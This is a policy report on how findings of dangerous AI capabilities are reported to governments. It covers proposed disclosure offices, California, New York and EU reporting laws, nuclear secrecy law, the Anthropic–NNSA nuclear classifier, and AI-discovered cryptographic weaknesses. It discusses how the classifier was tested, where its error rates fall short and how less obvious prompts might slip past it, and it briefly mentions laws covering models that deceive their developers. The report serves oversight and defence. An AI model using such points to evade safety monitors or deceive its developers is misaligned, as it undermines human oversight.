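O’Brien and colleagues proposed such an office in 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. They call their scheme Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, "dual-use" meaning that a capability could help defenders as well as attackers. Suppose that an outside evaluator finds, before a model's release, that it gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. No harm has occurred. Under the scheme, the finding would travel like this:

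1. The evaluator tells the developer, which has a legal duty to tell the coordinator, the office that collects these reports. If the developer stays silent, the evaluator can use a whistleblower channel to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator's staff confirm that the finding concerns biology, judge its urgency and send it to a standing group of agencies that deals with biological weapons.
3. The group's leader, tentatively the Department of Health and Human Services, checks the finding and brings in other members, such as the Centers for Disease Control and parts of the State and Defense departments.
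4. The group may ask the developer to restrict access, work with DNA suppliers on better screening and look for ways to speed up vaccines.
5. If the threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council take over the response.

CISA would lead on hacking, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. No agency is the obvious choice to lead on models that act on their own in dangerous ways, so the coordinator would handle those cases itself.

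O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting reports by urgency with an adapted version of CISA's method for software flaws. That method assigns each flaw a priority, from "track" to "act", based on factors such as how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm the public would suffer. They note that one official might use "high" for a capability expected to cause 10 deaths and another for one expected to cause 1,000, so everyone would need to agree on rough magnitudes first. They also want a legal deadline for developers but don't propose a specific one. The cybersecurity rules they cite allow 72 hours in one case and one hour in another.

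The office would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. At the upper end, that is about 67 reports per employee. An office this size could not also handle the thousands of software flaws that models now find, but those should go to software maintainers anyway.

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious choice of agency to act as coordinator and compared four candidates. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would have the AI expertise, and companies might talk to it more freely because it is not a regulator. CISA already ran a large system for sharing information about cyber threats, and an Energy Department office had links to the national laboratories. The fourth candidate was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency.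 *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo based on the same research, recommended BIS. The bureau already received reports on AI capabilities under a presidential order, understood AI hardware and knew the companies that supply computing power.

### The federal duty that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government information about their training and safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter.

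The duty rested on one section of the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues thought the duty might not survive in court. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before a court could rule on the duty, and the Commerce Department never completed the rule. BIS therefore lost its main advantage over the other candidates. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, relies on developers to volunteer.

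### Sharing findings with other developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending reports to other developers and independent experts as well as governments. Governments would receive everything, including details of a model's design and training, while the others would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive those of others.

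In the pathogen case, other companies could test their own models before releasing them. But the scheme's list of information to share with them includes evidence that a model can explain how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen. A rival needs to know how to run the test and that the result was bad, not what the model answered. The rule about contributing is also a problem, because the least cooperative developer would miss the warnings and might release the most dangerous model.

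Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients in their own fields, and that a developer could tell some agencies about a dangerous capability without telling all of them. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing thoroughly. A reporting law would therefore work better alongside a duty to test.

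### The duties now in force

Two US states and the European Union now impose reporting duties. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets out that state's terms.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
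| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What triggers an incident report | Mainly death, injury or other harm; also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A "critical safety incident" | A serious incident, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
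| Other reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Periodic reports on internal use | A report on each model by about the time of its release |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Employees and individual contractors, under general labour law | Workers, contractors and contractors' staff who report breaches |

Governor Hochul first signed New York's law in December 2025, and amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says she thought the original bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*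 (2025).

Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's financial regulator may approve such a standard, and California's emergency office has a similar power. If the federal government wrote a suitable standard, a federal office could therefore become the main recipient of reports without either state repealing its law.

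Congress could also override the states. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. Neither draft has become law. If Congress removed the states' reporting requirements without replacing them, the United States would have no mandatory reporting.

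### The pathogen finding under each law

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But a developer has to report such a risk as an incident only if it materialises and causes harm, so the pathogen finding would not qualify. Yet the legislature wrote in the same law that timely reporting should help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

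California might still hear of the finding in two other ways. First, large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that got the pathogen result just after sending one summary might not mention it until the next, three months later, if at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use.

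Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can remove details to protect public safety, but must explain the removal as far as they safely can. Even with details removed, the summary would probably reveal that the model had raised a biological concern, but the government would have had no time to prepare before the release. A developer that decided not to release the model would not have to publish anything.

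New York's reporting duty has the same weakness because it also applies only after an incident. The state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act and might be able to ask for more, but the act does not take effect until January.

The EU comes closest to requiring a report. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold, so officials should at least know that the model exists. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time they put it on the European market. That report ought to include the pathogen result. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. But a developer that kept its model out of Europe might never have to send the report.

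Because of these gaps, a developer has the fewest duties when it cautiously shelves the model. Governments would still want to know about that model, because someone could steal it and another company might be months from building an equivalent.

None of these laws requires the evaluator to report anything. SB 53 also does not release an outside evaluator from a confidentiality agreement, because its ban on contracts that prevent disclosure covers only the developer's own employees.

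### Employees, outside researchers and foreigners

An employee of the developer is in a better position than the evaluator if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, because SB 53 protects these employees. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. If the developer then punishes them and they show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

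The pathogen result alone might not meet this standard while the model is kept secure, but a plan to release the model with weak safeguards probably would. CAISI is a federal authority, but METR and UK AISI are not, so this protection would not cover an employee who reported the finding to either of them. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and staying silent about a capability finding alone may be legal.

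New York may offer more protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* includes a ban on firing employees who flag risks in its outline of the bill, but the state's general labour law is a firmer basis for protection. It covers employees and individual contractors who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health, even if nobody has broken a law. EU rules cover more people, including the staff of a company's contractors, but are meant for reports of legal breaches. An evaluator's employee could safely report that a developer had hidden the pathogen result from the AI Office, but would have less protection for reporting the result itself before any report was due.

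A researcher outside the developer could make the same discovery once the model was public. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the emergency office doesn't have to review such reports, and a capability that has hurt no one doesn't count as an incident. The researcher could write to the developer or to CAISI, but might not get an answer. Trying to prove the finding could also be dangerous or illegal. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who makes a controlled substance to check that a model's instructions work. The researcher should leave that confirmation to an authorised laboratory.

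A foreign researcher can use the same public channels or go to an institute at home, if there is one. In Britain that would be UK AISI, which already works with CAISI. A researcher elsewhere may have to send the finding abroad, and export controls then become a problem. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that passing on controlled weapons-related findings can expose an AI company to civil penalties and criminal liability, so that staying silent can be legally safer. Individuals have the same reason to be careful. A first message can name the model, state the type of danger and the strength of the evidence, and ask for a secure channel for the rest. The researcher will probably hear little back, because access to classified information would largely be limited to US citizens.

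### What developers have promised

Some developers have promised to tell governments more than the law requires. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 committed it to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made a weaker commitment, to "aim to share information" with governments if a model reached a dangerous threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

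The pathogen finding would probably have led to a notice under Anthropic's version, but under Google DeepMind's the company could have left it unreported if it concluded that its safeguards had dealt with the risk. Defenders would still benefit from knowing about the finding, since safeguards can fail and other developers may not have any.

These promises have some legal force in California, where a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million for not following its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. They found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, but they may still make the change. The penalty also gives a developer a reason to phrase its promises vaguely. A direct legal duty to report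 capability findings would avoid this.

### One desk or several

A single office for receiving reports is better for the finder. The pathogen evaluator could otherwise spend days working out whether to call the health department, Homeland Security or the Pentagon. Companies would also have one form to fill in and one set of officials to get to know. But an official who can judge a virology test may know little about power grids, so specialists have to lead the response. O'Brien and colleagues propose central intake with specialist follow-up, and would still let a company call a trusted contact at the health department directly.

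Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, prefers to fill gaps and leave working arrangements alone. Hersman proposes a centre where companies and intelligence agencies could share classified information. It would start with biology, because companies have no established channel to the government for biological threats. Unlike an ordinary intake desk, the centre could tell a developer whether, for example, a known terrorist group is looking for the kind of help the developer's model gives. It would take longer to set up than an intake desk because it needs secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

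The best design seems to be a central office that receives reports and has specialists follow up. That office does not need to hold much information. For now, CAISI is the most sensible US body to receive most findings, because it can repeat the test and already works with the security agencies. However, it has no permanent leader, and a notice could easily stall there. A finder should ask for a reply by a stated date and send a copy to the specialist agency, such as CISA for hacking. Nuclear findings need separate treatment because the information may be classified as soon as it exists.

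The more information an office holds, the more damage a leak would do. O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. They would still ask for the location of the computers used to train the model. The location could help a thief or saboteur and has little bearing on whether the model can help make a pathogen, so the coordinator should not collect it routinely. The model's answers are even more dangerous, and the finder should give them only to the specialists who need to check them.

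A recipient might also use the finding to carry out attacks. Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients among the hazards of reporting. The NSA is the clearest example of such a recipient, because it both defends networks and breaks into them. Hersman would keep the new centre out of foreign intelligence collection and law enforcement. But Hersman also wants the NSA and CIA to take part, and their staff would still know what they had learned when they returned to their own agencies.

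In biology, testing a reported capability can look like weapons work, even when it is done in good faith. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a Defense Department laboratory tests whether an AI tool's pathogen designs are viable. Other governments might reasonably wonder what else the laboratory was doing with those designs. A civilian laboratory working with harmless substitutes would cause less suspicion, but its results would be less conclusive.

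Whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee who fears that an agency will turn a capability into a weapon. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so that part of the law would probably not cover the employee. A developer that reports voluntarily has more bargaining power, because it can ask for written limits before it hands anything over. Homeland Security already signs information-sharing agreements with such limits, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting them for AI. The agency would promise to use the finding only for agreed purposes, to the extent that the law allows. That qualification could matter a great deal in an emergency, so the developer should still withhold anything the agency does not need for defence.

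## Nuclear findings and classified information

An evaluator can ask an outside biologist to check whether a model's advice on making a pathogen is sound, but showing an outsider its advice on designing a nuclear weapon may be a crime, because US law can treat such information as secret from the moment it exists. For nuclear risks, government staff with security clearances have therefore tested models themselves and told developers what to watch for without revealing any secrets.

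### Information that is born secret

Most classified information is secret because a government official decided that it should be. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1980) of classified information list one category separately. This is Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
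- the use of that material to produce energy.

Under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, Restricted Data stays classified until officials determine that publishing it would not pose an undue risk. Lawyers often call this information "born secret" because the definition covers all such data, whoever produced it. For example, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home may have created a state secret.

The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a court to block publication in advance, which American courts hardly ever do.

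### The Progressive case

The main test of this law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance and only a few undergraduate science courses, had spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources and, with the Energy Department's permission, toured weapons plants and interviewed staff. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, planned to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and stifled debate. According to the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine sent the department a copy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details.

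Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine decided to publish, and on 8 March the government sued. It claimed that the article contained a core of previously unpublished information, and that it could censor facts from public sources if the combination would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that the First Amendment did not allow censorship based on conjecture.

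Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. Evaluators of AI models now try to measure the same kind of head start. Warren also reasoned that a court could later reverse a mistaken ban on publication, whereas a mistake that led to nuclear war would be irreversible.

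The injunction lasted about six months. In that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by accident, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not put it in the public domain. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, describing his own weapon design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

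No appeals court has decided whether the government can constitutionally suppress a design that a private person worked out from public sources. Congress held hearings on the "born secret" rule but left it in place.

The lawsuit also gave information away. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified material. Hansen had already based a competition on this problem. Entrants had to design a hydrogen bomb, and the winner would be the first person whose entry the Energy Department classified.

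### Evaluators without clearance

A language model can do something like what Morland did, since it was trained on a vast amount of public material and can combine it. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for text written by a computer. Whether a court would apply the definition to a model's answer is uncertain, because the courts never settled the question for a human author.

Suppose an evaluator without clearance asks an unreleased model about nuclear weapon design and gets a long, confident answer. A physicist could reject obvious nonsense but might not be able to tell a correct detail from a plausible error, because the correct design is not in the open literature. The evaluator could easily report an invented answer as a catastrophe or dismiss a correct one.

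Evaluators normally keep transcripts as evidence, but a transcript of a nuclear finding might be Restricted Data stored on an ordinary company server, and the evaluator might have to delete it or hand it over. Emailing it to colleagues could count as disclosure, especially if some of them are abroad. An evaluator who tells only the government is probably safe from prosecution, since that is hard to describe as helping a foreign nation. But the government may refuse to say whether the model's answer is right, because a yes would confirm the secret and a classification order would come close to doing so.

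A security clearance gives people access to secret evidence but restricts whom they can tell about it. Lawyers for The Progressive accepted clearances to see the secret evidence in the magazine's case, and then could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and his editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements. A cleared evaluator might similarly learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to explain why to the developer, let alone the public.

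An uncleared evaluator should avoid asking for design details. It can test a model's general nuclear knowledge on declassified material, and stop if the answers start to go beyond that material. It should then tell the developer and the Energy Department which model it tested and what type of question it asked, and let cleared staff repeat the test.

### How Anthropic and the government tested Claude

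The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, has staff with the security clearances to do this and has worked with Anthropic.

1. In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.
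2. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, meaning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of classification that let it share the list with the company.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic wrote test prompts based on examples from NNSA, some harmful and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and Anthropic invented them instead of using real conversations so as to protect users' privacy.
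5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

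These figures imply that most of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). In a test of 300 prompts, that would leave only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

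A rate like that would be a serious problem, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose a million conversations touch on the subject and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those, but if it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, Anthropic would have to find them among some 10,000 false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though a careful spy would presumably send less obvious prompts.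 Anthropic's announcement gave no error rates for real conversations.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Any that do will depend on NNSA's continued cooperation, which is not guaranteed. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

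Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would struggle to find anyone else qualified to update the indicators or test newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy tests but none on nuclear tests. NNSA may have tested those models in secret.

### Doubts about the classifier

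Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

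Keeping secrets out of a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't work some of them out. As far as anyone knows, Morland never saw a classified document on nuclear weapons, yet the physicist and Nobel laureate Hans Bethe told the court that sizeable portions of Morland's article should be classified. NNSA's testers were trying to establish whether Claude can work out such secrets, but Anthropic published the classifier's scores and not what the testers got out of the model, so the public can't tell whether the danger the classifier guards against is real or hypothetical.

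The knowledge may also not matter much. An article of the same title in Briefly points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. It is disputed whether any new country has developed a hydrogen bomb since Morland's article came out in 1979, which gives this view some support. For a terrorist group, getting plutonium or enriched uranium is probably a much bigger obstacle than getting advice. A government with a weapons programme could save time by using a model to solve technical problems, as Warren feared, but it would be foolish to ask Claude when it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. The classifier is still probably worth having, because even a small chance of helping someone build a nuclear weapon justifies a modest precaution.

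The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the work. Both Anthropic and NNSA have an interest in calling the partnership a success, and nobody else can inspect the indicators. Publishing them would help people evade the classifier.

However, measuring false alarms doesn't require secrets. University nuclear engineers could write a few thousand ordinary coursework questions, and Anthropic could publish how many the classifier flags. Missed detections are harder to check, but Warren's ruling suggests a way. Before issuing the injunction, he offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances, but the mediation never took place. A similar group, independent of Anthropic and NNSA, could examine the classifier and publish only its conclusion.

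### Biology, chemistry and cyber

Anthropic thinks other national security fields could copy the partnership. The Federation of American Scientists warned long ago that other sciences might face the same problem. In a brief that Warren discussed in his ruling, it said recombinant DNA research could one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public needed to debate.

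In biology, much of the expertise is in universities and companies, so developers can test their models without the government's help. Officials could still turn their intelligence about attackers into indicators, much as NNSA did with its knowledge of weapons. False alarms would be more of a problem than in the nuclear case, because far more people have good reasons to ask about viruses than about bomb design. The nuclear approach probably suits chemical weapons better, because government laboratories are likely to know things about the newer agents that outsiders don't, and fewer legitimate users would need to ask about them.

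A list of suspicious topics would work worst for hacking, because a defender testing a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal attacking it, and the list would flag both. The indicators would also go out of date quickly as new flaws appeared. The US government has instead classified its tests and thresholds for whole models.

The "born secret" rule has no equivalent for private work in any of these fields, though the government has narrower powers, such as export controls and secrecy orders on patent applications. Around 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations examined patent secrecy, cryptography research outside government and Restricted Data in a single report, which suggests it saw them as related problems.

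Extending the rule would let the government stop a company from publishing information such as a model's recipe for a pathogen. But it would also leave biologists and security researchers unsure whether they could check, keep or discuss a finding, and outside experts do most of the checking in these fields. The rule also failed to keep the subject of Morland's article secret for long. Sharing indicators gives developers much of the benefit without creating this uncertainty for researchers.

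Officials can also try to restrict research without a secrecy law. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the agency's private effort over encryption in some ways to a secret regulatory regime. A company can refuse an informal request, but if it wants to contest one, it has no legal definition to dispute and, unlike *The Progressive*, no court order to appeal.

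## The cryptographic weaknesses reported in 2026

The NSA's encryption effort began after AI companies told it what their models could do. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. The only remedy is to replace the weakened algorithms wherever people use them.

### Shortcuts in the mathematics

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out. Similar methods let a phone check that an update came from the software's maker. Both uses rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main types, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover them from the product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer takes a point on a curve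 and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a special kind of addition. An attacker who sees only the first and last points has to find the secret number.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because nobody has found a good enough shortcut in decades of searching. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for solving one of these problems, but it may save too little work to help an attacker.

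For a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve, the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who could do a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still need 40,000 years, and cryptographers would call the curve broken even though nobody could use the attack. If someone then improved the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks. These figures are illustrative, because neither company has named the algorithms or explained how much easier they are to attack.

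### From private reports to public warnings

The private talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The companies had not defeated it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 30 November, Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST chose these two algorithms as standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. An unreleased Claude model had found a theoretical attack on some lattice problems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Anthropic could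 publish the method because nobody can use the attack in practice.

The NSA issued the official warning two days later, on 2 December, telling those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That night Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle endorsed the guidance, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

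Late in the afternoon of 3 December, NIST (2026) posted a short statement. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement named no algorithms and was not linked from NIST's home page. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, which seems to mean the lattice papers. It also told organisations to speed up their migration and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. It did not appear to address the secret findings, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, had reportedly heard about the companies' progress months earlier.

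Britain learned of the discovery when the NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not those in the lattice papers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. The British confirmation was clearer than that of the US agencies, which had left readers unsure whether they were talking about the lattice results.

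Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said they had reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were or how long the embargo lasted. The companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, that would be strong evidence that a third laboratory could find them too.

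Anthropic had published hashes for the bugs that Mythos Preview found, but the companies mentioned none for these findings.

### Replacing the algorithms

The remedy already exists, which makes this case easier than most capability findings. NIST had approved replacements before the companies found the weaknesses, and many organisations had begun to adopt them because of quantum computers. The work involves several steps, most of them in the NSA's advisory as Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, summarises it:

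1. List every system that uses public-key cryptography and record which algorithms it relies on.
2. Identify equipment that nobody can update, and decide whether to replace it or isolate it.
3. Move web and similar connections to TLS 1.3, a recent version of the protocol that secures them, with approved settings.
4. Modernise the system of digital certificates that lets computers check each other's identity.
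5. Switch to the new algorithms, test that everything still works and turn off the old ones.

Step 1 alone can take a large organisation a long time, since cryptography is buried in software, door locks, payment terminals and products from suppliers that may no longer exist. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new algorithm, so a bank that turned off the old one too early would lock out customers with old phones. In some devices, the code that checks software updates is built permanently into a chip, so the owner has to buy new hardware.

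Matishak and Martin report that an executive order signed in June 2026 requires the most important systems to use post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, with the full federal migration due by 2035. Otto gives the mandatory federal deadline as 2030, perhaps because it is the first date for the most important systems. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Google had set a target of 2029.

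Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They had expected to take several more years. The new schedule is probably the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings, because bringing the work forward is expensive. But they are young companies with mostly modern software, and a hospital or an electricity company could not easily match their pace.

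Organisations that cannot migrate soon have a partial stopgap. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Migration can't protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Delay therefore exposes more data even if no attacker yet knows of the weakness. Medical records sent in August, while the companies and the government were discussing the problem in private, may still be sensitive when an attack becomes practical.

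### Conflicting messages and guesses

People were already expecting bad news. Rumours had spread in late November that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that the AI companies almost certainly had one or more "bombshells" they had not disclosed.

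The official statements of 2 December did not calm people. The NSA described a "significant threat" in one, while it and its partners said in the other that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the attacks are impractical today and likely to improve, but neither statement explained this. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, then posted that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was urgent. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were both affected. Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack says were not very clear.

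Others urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories, according to Soghoian. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

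Cryptographers tried to infer the unnamed algorithm from the guidance, but everything they concluded is speculation. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argued that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to look for those curves, among others, but apparently tolerated RSA and a larger curve, P-384, for the time being. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

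However, the list has an innocent explanation. The NSA usually approves only one algorithm from each family, so Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that leaving one off doesn't mean the agency considers it insecure. None of the algorithms that operators were told to remove had approval for national security systems in the first place. The security expert Bruce Schneier separately wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. That makes Valsorda's guess more plausible, but the source is anonymous and neither company has confirmed it.

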